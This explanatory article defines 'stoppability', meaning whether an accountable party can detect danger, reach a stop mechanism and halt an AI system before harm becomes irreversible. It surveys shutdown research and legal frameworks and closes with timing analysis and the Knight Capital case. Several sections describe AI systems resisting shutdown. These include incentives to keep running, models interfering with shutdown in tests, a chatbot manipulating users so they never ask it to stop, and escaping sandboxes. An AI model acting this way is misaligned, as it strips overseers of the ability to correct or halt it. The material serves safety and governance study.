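# Stoppability: whether accountable people can reach and use an AI system's shutdown mechanism in time

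## Why having an off switch is not enough

An AI system has stoppability if some accountable party has the authority to stop it and can learn of a danger it poses, reach a working stop mechanism, and finish stopping it before the harm becomes irreversible. An accountable party is a person or body that must answer to others both for stopping the system and for failing to stop it. A stop mechanism is any means of ending or suspending the system's activity, such as a button, a revoked password, or a court order. A system can have several stop mechanisms and still lack stoppability. For example, the button may be behind a door that the night staff cannot open, or the only person allowed to press it may not hear of the problem until an hour after the damage.

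"Stoppability" has no settled definition in the literature. The nearest term in current use is "interruptibility". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as interruptible if its human operators can safely halt it at any time, temporarily or permanently, redirect it, and undo its actions, all by means the agent cannot interfere with. This is broader than stoppability in one way, since it includes undoing the agent's past actions. It is also looser, because it refers to "human operators" in general, and the operator who notices a danger may not have the authority to act on it.

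### Models, agents and the programs that run them

A model is a trained system that takes in text or other data and produces output, which is text in the case of the large language models behind chatbots. An AI agent is a system built around a model that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. The legal scholar Oren Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that an agent differs from an ordinary chatbot in its direct access to tools, which let it run code, change files, browse the web and use outside services. Some agents only propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, while others run continuously unless a person steps in.

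An agent program, often called a harness, operates these tools for the model. It is ordinary software that passes the task to the model, reads the reply, carries out any request in it, and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next output. To do this, the program needs credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys that let it use an account or service. Perez stresses this division of labour. When a model produces a request to send an email, the email is sent only if the program that holds the account executes the request. Likewise, any output in which a model resists its own shutdown is only text until a program acts on it.

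A company might let an agent pay its suppliers overnight. The model reads each invoice and outputs a payment request, and the agent program, which holds the credential for the company's bank account, submits the payment. To stop the payments, somebody can revoke the credential, close the account or cut the connection. These measures act on the program, so they work whatever the model outputs.

Revoking a credential halts only the programs that depend on it, and an agent with permission to write and run code may already have started others. Perez himself warns that stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. The measures also work only if someone both knows that the payments are going wrong and has administrator access to the account. At two in the morning, there may be no such person at the company.

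### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that although machines are in theory subject to human criticism, that criticism may come too late to matter. He was disputing the belief that people can interfere with a machine's operation whenever they like because they made it. For example, a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before he can stop the car.

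Wiener thought people could fail to control a machine because they lacked information, as well as because they reacted too slowly. He regarded human control as a feedback process, in which people act on information about what is happening. Even if some action would change the machine's course, that is not enough if nobody has the information that would lead them to take it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be healthy, but the patient cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their body.

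Two of his other examples do not depend on a fast machine. The sorcerer's apprentice has set a broom to carrying water, and he might drown while searching his master's books for the charm that stops it. The owner of a bottle factory run by a program for maximum output may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. The apprentice knows the danger but lacks reach, meaning practical access to the stop from where he is. The factory owner could have stopped the line on any day of those six months, but he did not know he needed to.

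Wiener advised that people who use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" should first make certain that its purpose is the one they really want. This is sensible, but it is little help to someone who has already got the purpose wrong.

### Whether the machine will allow it

Later researchers focused on whether a machine whose purpose may be wrong will let people switch it off. Almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to keep running, since it can achieve little once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it in an often-quoted line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without interfering. Some models have interfered with shutdown in controlled tests, which Perez takes as evidence that the behaviour is possible, but not that it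 is common.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong study machines that learn from rewards. They describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it goes out, it rains and a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. This gives the robot more incentive to stay indoors, because its learning process treats the shutdowns as part of the job. Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour and requiring the robot to keep learning as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already meets this requirement, because it bases the value of each action on the best action that could follow. Sarsa, a similar method, needs a simple modification because it bases the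 value on whatever action actually follows, even a forced one.

Orseau and Armstrong's model starts after someone has pressed the button. They state that its probabilities do not represent the chance that a human will press the button.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a robot would have a positive reason to leave its switch alone. Their robot is considering an action whose value to a human it does not know. It can act at once, it can switch itself off (which counts as zero), or it can announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. To put numbers on this, suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if the human always judges correctly, since she blocks the bad case and lets the good one through.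 The general expression for the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action, E is the average over the robot's beliefs about that value, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead. In the example Δ is 4. With a perfectly rational human Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot believes that the action could turn out either good or bad.

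The result depends on the human's judgement. If the woman in the example chose wrongly in four cases out of ten, waiting would be worth exactly as much as acting at once. If she erred more often, the robot would serve her better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. In the game, the robot always announces its plan to a person who is present and waits for her answer. In practice this resembles the most cautious kind of agent, which only proposes actions, more than an agent that pays invoices all night.

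*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) states the difficulty more generally, as that of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about agents that behave as if they had beliefs and preferences. The first shows that, under conditions that look innocent, an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. The second shows that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. The third shows that an agent patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. The results apply to agents that satisfy the theorems'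 conditions, and Thornley offers them as a guide to which condition a designer might try to break.

Thornley specifies that the button must always be operational and within our control, so that we could press it whenever we wanted to. The shutdown problem is then to design an agent that will leave the button in that state. Whether the button is in that state to begin with depends on staffing, access rights and the people on duty, which decision theory barely addresses. Thornley also assumes that all humans want the same things, though he acknowledges in a note that this is false.

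*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI its own shutdown as its main goal and useful work as a fallback. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed software environments that limit what a program can access. Developers would deliberately make the inner sandbox weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it, and they would put a simple shutdown button just outside. They would make the outer sandbox as strong as they could. For example, a single visit to a public website might trigger the shutdown. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could then achieve its main goal at once, while a weaker AI would be left with the work its developers gave it.

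Conitzer lists the assumptions that a proof of safety would need. For every kind of dangerous ability, an AI must be able to escape the inner sandbox while its abilities are still below the dangerous level. Developers must test such an AI before they try anything stronger. The AI must then escape and press the button immediately, and the developers must stop creating stronger AI. He calls these assumptions strong, and he worries in particular that developers would respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and starting again. So even an AI that tries to shut itself down depends partly on people for safety. Conitzer finds a similar dependence in designs that let humans decide when to shut an AI down. These designs need people who can judge when to do so, and who will act on that judgement while the AI is still bringing them benefits.

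### What a compliant system leaves open

Suppose the research on corrigibility succeeded completely, and every agent halted as soon as it received a valid command. Officials at the British Foreign Office once put the practical question to a visitor whom they had invited to discuss AI: if it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it? The visitor's answer, later a post on an online forum, dwelt on the mechanics of what it called "un-unpluggability" and treated the machine's motives as a separate matter. It gave six properties that make a system hard to unplug:

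- rapidity, when a system gains power or influence faster than people can react;
- imperceptibility, when nobody notices its power or its harmful effects until too late;
- robustness, when backups and duplicate parts keep it running after one part goes down;
- dependence, when switching it off would damage other things that people value;
- defence, which can range from weapons and hacking to propaganda and legal protection;
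- expansion, when the system spreads or people copy it.

The list is an argument by analogy, without measurements, and the post does not claim that the list is complete. It is useful because few of its items require a disobedient machine. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious defect, and they plan for someone pulling out a power supply. Companies compete to make their products fast and to make customers rely on them. A developer following ordinary good practice can therefore build a system that is fast, robust and relied upon, all of which make it harder to stop. Defence is closest to the behaviour that the off-switch papers study, but even then the defenders may be human.

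Dependence also raises the question of who "we" are when people say that we can unplug a system. Anyone whose income or comfort depends on the system has a reason to oppose its removal, and the more ambiguous the danger, the harder it is to agree to stop it. The forum post raises this question but barely develops it. Thornley assumes a single human will, so the question doesn't arise in his problem. Perez puts it near the centre of his. He argues that a switch is only a technical device, and that stopping a system is a legal and institutional practice that must settle who may stop what and on what evidence.

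At the company that pays its suppliers overnight, a night-shift clerk notices at two o'clock that the agent is paying some invoices twice. She has no access to the bank credential, and the administrator who controls it is asleep. When he wakes, he hesitates because suppliers are waiting for legitimate payments and only the finance director may suspend them. The director agrees at four, the administrator revokes the credential, and the agent makes no further payments. The agent never resisted anyone, but by then some of the duplicate money has left the recipients' accounts and the company cannot get it back.

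## The conditions a system must meet to be stoppable

Whether an AI system is stoppable depends on who would stop it, what harm they want to prevent and the circumstances. For example, the administrator of an agent that pays a company's suppliers overnight can stop it at two in the afternoon, when he is at his desk, but not at two in the morning, when he is asleep. During the day, he can keep duplicate payments from emptying the account over a week, but he can't prevent the first duplicate, because the bank sends it within seconds. Saying only that the agent "can be stopped" leaves open who would stop it and what harm that would prevent.

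For a given party, harm and set of circumstances, a system is stoppable if it meets five conditions:

- effect: some stop mechanism would end the activity that leads to the harm;
- reach: the party can operate that mechanism from where they are, with the tools and credentials they have;
- authority: the party has a recognised entitlement to use the mechanism, or to order someone else to use it;
- evidence: the party has enough evidence of the danger to justify a stop;
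- timing: the stop is complete before the point of no return, the moment after which stopping no longer prevents the harm.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Revoking the bank credential does not stop the night's payments if the agent program has already sent them to the bank as a single batch. An administrator on a plane with no internet connection lacks reach. A clerk who knows the administrator's password has reach but no authority. A finance director may have all the powers she needs but see only a daily total, so she cannot tell duplicate payments from a busy day's legitimate ones.

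The same party must also meet all the conditions. When the agent began paying invoices twice, the clerk had the evidence, the finance director had the authority and the administrator had the credential. Nobody had all three, so nobody could stop the payments. A group can count as one party, since companies and hospitals act through several people, but the time its members spend finding and persuading one another then counts towards the time to stop. In the example, that took two hours. Perez regards this kind of division between people as the central problem with AI agents. Whoever has the legal authority to halt an agent may lack the technical means, and whoever is best placed to notice the danger may have neither.

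### Why the party must be accountable

A party that must answer both for halting a system needlessly and for failing to halt it in time has a reason to weigh one mistake against the other. It also has a reason to keep the means of stopping the system in working order, since a lost password would be a poor excuse at an inquiry. An operator who would lose her job over a false alarm, but would never have to explain a harm she let happen, has every reason to wait. If she is instead blamed for every accident and never for a false alarm, she will halt the system at the first odd reading, and the people who depend on it will soon look for a way around her.

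A system must meet the five conditions even if someone is accountable for it. Perez criticises laws that place a person beside a machine and then hold that person responsible when it fails. He uses "liability sponge", a term Elish and Hwang coined in a study of aviation, for someone who takes the blame without having control. If an employer makes the night clerk responsible for the payment agent but does not give her the credential or the right to suspend it, she becomes a liability sponge and the agent is as hard to stop as before.

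### Perez's four dimensions

Perez divides the subject differently, into four dimensions that any legal scheme for stopping a technology has to settle:

- technical affordances: what can be stopped, at what point, by whom, how quickly, and with what risk of collateral harm;
- interruption authority: who may stop what, under which conditions and against whose objection;
- epistemic triggers: what evidence is enough to justify a stop;
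- epistemic standing: whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop.

Affordances cover effect, reach and much of timing, and the two schemes treat authority in nearly the same way. Triggers are close to the evidence condition, but a trigger is a threshold that somebody can write down in advance, whereas the evidence condition requires that the party actually has evidence that meets the threshold. For example, a chemical plant with an exact shutdown temperature but a broken thermometer has a trigger but doesn't meet the evidence condition.

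Epistemic standing, or whose knowledge counts, adds something the five conditions do not cover. In Perez's description of railways, a passenger's knowledge counts. She may pull the alarm without any training, and the driver and controllers then check her report. At a process plant, certified experts and officials are the ones whose knowledge counts. In the payments case, the clerk was right at two o'clock, but under the company's rules her judgment was not a reason to suspend anything.

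Perez's main example is a dispute of June 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the government cited a demonstrated way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, while arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known. The five conditions explain little about this case, because Anthropic was able to cut off access and did so. Perez's dimensions cover what the parties disagreed about: who should hold the authority, what evidence should be enough, and who should make the final decision on whether a model is safe. His scheme also covers the damage that a stop can do, since a stop can meet all five conditions and still be a mistake.

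The five conditions apply to a particular party on a particular occasion, with a deadline. A legislature could carefully settle each of Perez's dimensions and still leave a system that nobody can stop at two in the morning. Perez recognizes this danger, but he presents it as a finding about AI agents, based on comparing the dimensions. The five conditions address it in the definition itself, by requiring one accountable party to have authority, reach and evidence before the point of no return.

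### Carey and Everitt's formal account

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines mathematically what makes an agent one that a person can really shut down. The paper's example is a chatbot whose developer trained it to keep people talking as long as possible. Some users value the conversation, and others would be better off without it. The bot could shape the conversation so that an unhappy user never asks it to stop, or it could open a new chat window after she has asked.

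Carey and Everitt represent such cases as a chain of causes:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is what the agent does before the human decides. H is the human's request, where H = 0 means "shut down". D₂ is the agent's response to the request. S is whether the agent and any agents it has created have actually shut down, where S = 0 means they have. U is the value of the outcome to the human, where zero is neutral. Because D₂ and S are separate, Carey and Everitt can describe an agent that tries to obey but fails because it has already started other agents, and a human who shuts the agent down directly, whatever it decides.

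An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three requirements. Obedience means that it shuts down with certainty when told to:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The term do(H = 0) stands for a request imposed from outside, whatever the human would otherwise have done. So the agent must obey even requests the human would never ordinarily make.

Vigilance concerns the human. She is vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever, given the information she has, she could expect to do better with the agent off:

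if E[U | i] < E[U_off | i], then H = 0

Here E is an average, i is her information, and U_off is the value of the outcome if the agent shuts down. She can ask for shutdown more often than necessary, or even always, and still be vigilant. The agent must behave so that she is vigilant with probability 1.

Caution requires that shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave the human below the neutral level:

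E[U_off] ≥ 0

Without this requirement, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant human has no reason to switch off an agent if she would be worse off without it.

From these requirements Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent benefits the human on average, or at least does not harm her. The proof takes each state of information that she might be in. Where she would do better with the agent off, vigilance ensures that she asks and obedience ensures that it stops, so she gets U_off. Everywhere else, letting the agent run is at least as good on average as stopping it. Taking the cases together gives

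E[U] ≥ E[U_off] ≥ 0

where the second inequality is caution. In the chatbot example, a bot that refrains from manipulation and obeys has an expected value of 1/2.

An agent might instead work out when the human would be better off without it, and shut down then, whatever she asks. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment. Combined with caution, it also benefits her on average, and it doesn't need her constant attention, but it gives her less control. They describe a bot that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she requests, having correctly inferred what she values. The bot serves her well until her values change and she wants only to be obeyed. Its expected value to her is then −1, whereas shutting it down would have given her 0. They prove that an obedient agent that ensures vigilance does at least as well as a shutdown would, even if the human's values and behaviour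 change, as long as she stays vigilant. They also prove that only such an agent can offer this guarantee.

Obedience satisfies most of the effect condition, one of the five conditions for stoppability, because shutdown (S = 0) requires the agent's offshoots to stop too. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that shutdown is harder to define for an advanced system, which may run an electricity network or have passed its work to other agents.

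They assume that the human can reach the shutdown mechanism and has the authority to use it. The variable H always has a value, so the human can always make her request. There is also only one human, and her request is always valid. A modeller could represent a locked door by a human who never asks for shutdown, but this would misclassify her lack of access as a lack of vigilance.

The evidence condition is met only in part. Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or silence to avoid shutdown. But a human is vigilant only relative to what she knows. Suppose an agent's plan is worth 1 in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred and −50 in the remaining case, and she cannot tell the cases apart. The plan is worth 0.49 on average, so a vigilant human lets it go ahead, and one time in a hundred she suffers the harm. The theorem holds in this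 example, even though nobody had the evidence to prevent the harm.

The chain specifies the order of events but not how long they take. An obeyed request always takes effect before the value of the outcome is settled, however long a real shutdown would take. Harm that the agent does early, at D₁, counts against the caution condition, but only as part of an average. Carey and Everitt suggest reading the chain as a snapshot of a longer process in which the agent can shut down at every moment, but a system that takes ten minutes to shut down may have no moment at which it can do so.

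The definitions are also hard to apply, because vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true values. Carey and Everitt concede that a developer who knew those values could simply build an agent to pursue them. Their account is still valuable as a precise target. It also supports treating stoppability as a relation, since it describes shutdown instructability as a joint property of the agent and the human, which an agent has only relative to a particular person and interaction.

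### Neighbouring ideas

Corrigibility is a disposition of the system itself, while stoppability depends on whether accountable people can reach and use its shutdown mechanism in time. The payment agent never resisted anyone, but no one could stop it at night. An agent that would resist is still stoppable if someone can cut its power in a way it cannot block.

Perez argues that stopping is narrower than human oversight, in which a person supervises an automated system, because a stop is a last resort for when ordinary supervision has failed. It is also broader, because a machine can stop without human involvement, as when a control system halts itself and only then calls for a person. Such an automatic cut-off is a stop mechanism, and often the fastest one available, but it guards only against dangers its designers foresaw. For any other danger, some party must still be able to trigger it.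 Oversight can also exist only on paper. Perez cites Ben Green, who examined forty-one oversight policies and concluded that they lend algorithms legitimacy by relying on checks that people cannot perform.

Reversibility, the ability to undo what a system has done, gives people more time to stop the system before the harm becomes permanent. If a storage service keeps deleted files for thirty days, a company whose records are wrongly deleted by an agent has a month to notice. Stopping the agent only prevents further deletions, so somebody still has to restore the files.

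A general power to regulate may include the power to ban a product, but that is often very different from the power to stop one that is running. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires certain high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure that the people overseeing them can use. Separately, it allows national authorities to have a non-compliant system corrected, withdrawn or recalled, and gives the operator up to fifteen working days to comply. As Perez points out, no authority has any power over the button. Officials who can order a recall therefore have some authority over the system but cannot reach its shutdown mechanism, and a deadline in weeks is too slow to prevent a harm that takes an hour.

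### The child and the oven

In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent controlling an internet-connected oven lets it overheat. The only person in the kitchen is a child who has no account with the service and does not understand the system. Perez classes this as a failure of authority and access.

Each party lacks something different that is needed to stop the oven. The child may see the smoke, but she cannot log in, and nobody has given her permission to control the oven. Her parent is at work with the right app on his phone but doesn't know anything is wrong. The company that runs the agent could cut the agent's connection to the oven, but it knows even less about the kitchen than the parent does. If the parent's phone sounded an alarm when the oven reached a dangerous temperature, he would meet the evidence condition and could stop the oven as long as he had a signal and the fire had not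 started.

Perez would instead require manufacturers to fit such equipment with a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use to begin a safe stop, without credentials or technical knowledge. This would be a clear improvement, because the child could reach the control, and if the law also invited everyone present to use it, she would have the authority to do so.

Strictly speaking, the oven would still not be stoppable by her, because a small child is not accountable. If she got scared and hid, she would not have failed in any duty. Without the accountability requirement, the manufacturer could fit the control, call the oven stoppable and leave the household's safety to whoever wandered into the kitchen. The manual control makes a good outcome more likely, since a child could use it to prevent a fire, but the parent or the company that put an agent in charge of the oven would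 still need to have someone who must respond.

### A stop that anyone can use

An escalator's emergency button is designed for whoever is nearest. A rider who sees someone fall has the evidence she needs, can reach the button, needs no permission and can stop the machine at once. Every adult on the escalator meets these conditions, but no particular person has to press the button. Perez notes that London's transport byelaws make it an offence to set off an emergency system without reasonable cause. That makes riders answerable for a wrongful stop, but he mentions no matching penalty for failing to press the button. He adds that when everyone can stop a machine, it may be impossible to trace responsibility afterwards, and he cites a 1997 Maryland case in which the court refused to infer that the store operating the escalator was negligent.

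An escalator is stoppable when an attendant is on duty whose job includes stopping it. Without an attendant, anyone can stop it, but no one is responsible for doing so. This may be acceptable, because someone in the crowd will usually act and most stops do little damage.

The same openness is much more dangerous in a system that takes commands from a distance. Perez describes an AI agent that wiped its files, gave up its administrator rights and shut down because a stranger using the owner's display name told it to. A prankster at an escalator has to stand beside it, in view of other people, while the stranger only had to type. An operator can guard against impostors by checking who is giving the command, but every check takes time and can lock out the right person. It will often be sensible to leave a physical control open to people on the spot and require proof of identity for remote commands.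 The oven, for example, would have a switch that the child could use, and the parent would need a password to turn it off remotely.

### Whether willingness should be a sixth condition

A party can meet all five conditions and still refuse to act. The finance director might have the evidence, the authority and the credential she needs to stop the payments, but let them run to avoid upsetting the suppliers. It may seem odd to call the system stoppable in that case.

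The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general from specific abilities with the example of a trained tennis player. When she stands on the service line with a racquet and a ball, she has the specific ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. When she is miles from any court and without her racquet, she still has the general ability but no opportunity to use it. The sleeping administrator likewise has only the general ability to revoke a credential, which he has done many times. The five conditions describe a specific ability, so his skill and job title do not make the agent stoppable while he is asleep.

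The player on the service line is able to serve even if she decides not to. On one traditional analysis, a person is able to do whatever she would do if she tried. By that test, the reluctant finance director is able to stop the payments. A good reason to accept this result is that if her refusal made the system unstoppable, she could defend herself by saying that nobody could have stopped it.

Keith Lehrer gave a well-known counterexample to the traditional analysis. He imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. This person would take a red sweet if he chose to, but he is incapable of choosing to. He is able to take the sweet according to the traditional analysis, yet he seems unable to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychological shortcomings can undermine an ability just as external obstacles can.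 An operator who freezes in an emergency, and could not bring himself to press the button whatever the reasons for doing so, likewise lacks the ability to stop the system. His employer should assign someone else to the shift.

A system therefore still counts as stoppable if the person who could stop it is merely unwilling, but being incapable of choosing counts as a failure of ability. Unwillingness and incapacity can be hard to tell apart in a real person. One drawback of leaving willingness out of the definition is that a system may count as stoppable for years while its owner, who profits from it, never stops it. A regulator needs to know both whether a party can stop a system and whether it will.

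### Degrees of stoppability

Another objection, which is correct, is that a yes-or-no property is too crude. Reach may be easy from the office, awkward from home and impossible from a train, and evidence may be strong or faint. Philosophical work on ability suggests a solution. Anthony Kenny pointed out that a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Similarly, a single successful stop, perhaps on a quiet afternoon with the whole team watching, is weak evidence that a system is stoppable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaster holds that someone has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to act. For stoppability, these are the situations in which the system is becoming dangerous and the party sets out to stop it. How high the proportion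 must be depends on the harm. A company might accept 90 per cent for an agent that sends out newsletters, but would be reckless to accept it for one that controls a chemical reactor.

The figure for the whole can be much lower than the figures for its parts. Suppose that each of the five conditions holds on 90 per cent of dangerous occasions, and that each is independent of the others. The probability that all of them hold is

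0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

so the party would fail about four times in ten, although an inspector who looked at any one condition would find it in fairly good order. To reach 0.9 overall, each condition would have to hold with a probability of about 0.98.

These numbers are only an illustration, and independence is doubtful. The conditions often fail together because they share a cause. At night the administrator sees no alerts, is far from his computer and takes longer to respond, so evidence, reach and timing all suffer. If all five conditions failed on the same occasions, the overall probability would be 0.9. That is better than the 0.59 that independence would give, but the failures would all come at the same predictable times, which an attacker or a resistant agent might look for. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. A party that waits for stronger evidence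 has less time left, and stricter identity checks protect authority but make the mechanism harder to reach. If no two conditions ever failed on the same occasion, each would prevent a stop on a different tenth of the dangerous occasions, and the overall probability would fall to 0.5. Without knowing how the conditions are related, we can conclude from five figures of 0.9 only that the overall probability is between 0.5 and 0.9.

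A second way to stop the system can raise this probability considerably. Suppose a security guard can cut the power to the server that runs the payment program, and this route also works with probability 0.59. If the two routes fail independently, both fail with probability 0.41 × 0.41, or about 0.17, so at least one works with probability 0.83. However, the second route creates another opportunity for a wrongful stop.

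Routes that look separate often have something in common. If the guard and the administrator rely on the same alarm, and the alarm works nine times in ten, the combined figure is

0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.9⁴)²] ≈ 0.79

where 0.9⁴ is the probability that the other four conditions hold for one route. If they must also wait for permission from the same finance director, whom they can reach nine times in ten, it falls to 0.75. The company could go on adding guards and switches, but as long as they all depend on that one alarm, the probability of a successful stop can never rise above 0.9.

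## Stopping before the harm becomes irreversible

A party stops a system in time only if the shutdown is complete before the harm becomes irreversible, and how soon that happens depends on the kind of harm.

### What makes a harm irreversible

A harm is irreversible once nobody has the means to restore what was lost while restoring it would still matter. Suppose an AI agent deletes a clinic's appointment list in the morning and a technician restores it from a backup in the evening. The loss of the list was reversible, but if a patient needed an injection by noon and nobody called her in, the backup may come too late for her. The point of no return was noon for the patient, but for the list it was when the last backup would have expired.

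The most familiar kind of irreversible harm is physical destruction, as when a house burns down or a person dies. Physics and biology determine when the harm becomes irreversible. No contract or regulation can change that moment, although a sprinkler can slow the fire.

Legal or financial finality depends on rules instead. After a payment settles, the money still exists and the recipient may be easy to find, but the bank will no longer accept an instruction to cancel. Banks, exchanges and legislators wrote the rules that determine when this happens, so they can change them. For example, a bank that settles payments within seconds could wait until the next morning to settle them.

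A release of information becomes irreversible when a copy reaches someone the owner cannot force to destroy it. Dhodapkar and Pishori write in *SafetyDrift* (2026), a preprint on predicting when AI agents will do harm, that "You cannot unleak data or unsend an email". A release often takes a single step, so the agent has to be stopped before it takes that step. Even after a release, the harm that would follow may still be preventable. If an agent publishes a password, for example, the owner can change it so that the published one no longer works, but a patient whose diagnosis is published has no similar remedy.

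Undoing an act restores what was there before, while compensating for it gives the injured party something of value instead. An insurer can compensate a family for a burnt house, but the family still will not have their photographs. Compensation also requires someone who can pay and whom the victim can identify, and no sum is enough for a death. Nor does it change when the harm becomes irreversible. A manager who calls a harm reversible because the company has insurance is describing who will bear the cost, which does not help anyone decide how quickly they need to stop the system.

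### The time condition

The time to stop runs from the start of the dangerous activity to its confirmed end. A stop comes in time if

t_detection + t_judgement + t_authorisation + t_access + t_execution + t_confirmation < T

where T is the time from the start of the activity to the point of no return. Detection lasts until evidence of the danger reaches someone who could act on it. That person must then judge whether it justifies a stop, obtain permission if she needs it, and get to the stop mechanism with the right credentials. Execution is the time the mechanism takes to work, including anything the system does while it winds down.

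An operator often cannot tell whether a stop has worked without checking. If the check shows that the system is still running, she needs time for a second attempt. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* gives a sensible standard for the check: the agent can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything.

The sum is accurate only if each stage starts after the previous one ends. If an engineer logs in while her director is still deciding, the two stages overlap and the total time is shorter than the sum.

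Industrial safety engineers already use a form of this condition. They call the time between a dangerous failure and the accident it will cause if nothing intervenes the "process safety time". Suppose a chemical reactor loses its cooling and will burst twelve minutes later. Within those twelve minutes, a sensor must register the rising temperature, a controller must respond, a valve must close, and the reactor must stop heating up. A common rule of thumb allows the safety system only half of the process safety time, which here is six minutes. Because the time is counted from the failure rather than the alarm, a slow sensor uses up some of it before anyone knows there is a problem.

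The idea also applies to AI agents, but the deadline is harder to estimate. An engineer can calculate how fast a particular reactor heats up, whereas an agent with access to email, files and a bank account could do several kinds of harm, each with its own deadline. Its operator does not know in advance which it will do, so she needs a separate estimate for each tool. She may have half an hour before a payment becomes irreversible, while an email may be irreversible as soon as the agent sends it.

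Suppose the agent that pays a company's suppliers begins issuing two wrong payments a minute. The company can cancel each payment until the bank settles it, 30 minutes after the agent issues it. An alert reaches the engineer on duty at minute 6. She needs 10 minutes to judge that the payments are wrong, 15 to get authorisation from the finance director, 4 to gain access to the account and 2 to revoke the agent's credential and cancel everything pending. The table compares this with what happens if the company has authorised her in advance.

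| Stage | Duration (minutes) | Finished at minute, asking the director | Finished at minute, authorised in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Judgement | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Authorisation | 15 | 31 | not needed |
| Access | 4 | 35 | 20 |
| Revocation and cancellation | 2 | 37 | 22 |

If she has to ask the director, she finishes at minute 37, after the agent has issued about 74 wrong payments. She cancels the 60 that are still pending, but the company loses the roughly 14 from the first seven minutes, which have already settled. If she already has the authority, she finishes at minute 22 and the company loses nothing. She also has eight minutes before the first payment settles to confirm the stop and try again if it failed.

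Better monitoring would have helped less. If a perfect alert had come at minute 0 and the wait for the director had been the same, she would have finished at minute 31 and the company would still have lost about two payments.

Each minute of delay after minute 30 adds two payments to the loss, so a late stop is still worth making. Many harms build up like this, but some happen all at once. If the reactor bursts at minute 12, closing the valve at minute 13 cannot prevent the explosion.

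### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes through trading software that did not use AI. The fullest account of how long Knight took to stop the software is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

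A few days before 1 August 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. An old program on that server no longer tracked how much of a customer's order it had filled, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

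Knight had evidence of the fault before the fault did any damage. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, one of its systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where it was coming from because the account held positions from several sources. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits that applied, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not linked it to any control that could block orders across the firm.

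The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no supervisory procedures to guide staff in a serious incident. It concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, they tried to find and repair the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too and made the problem worse.

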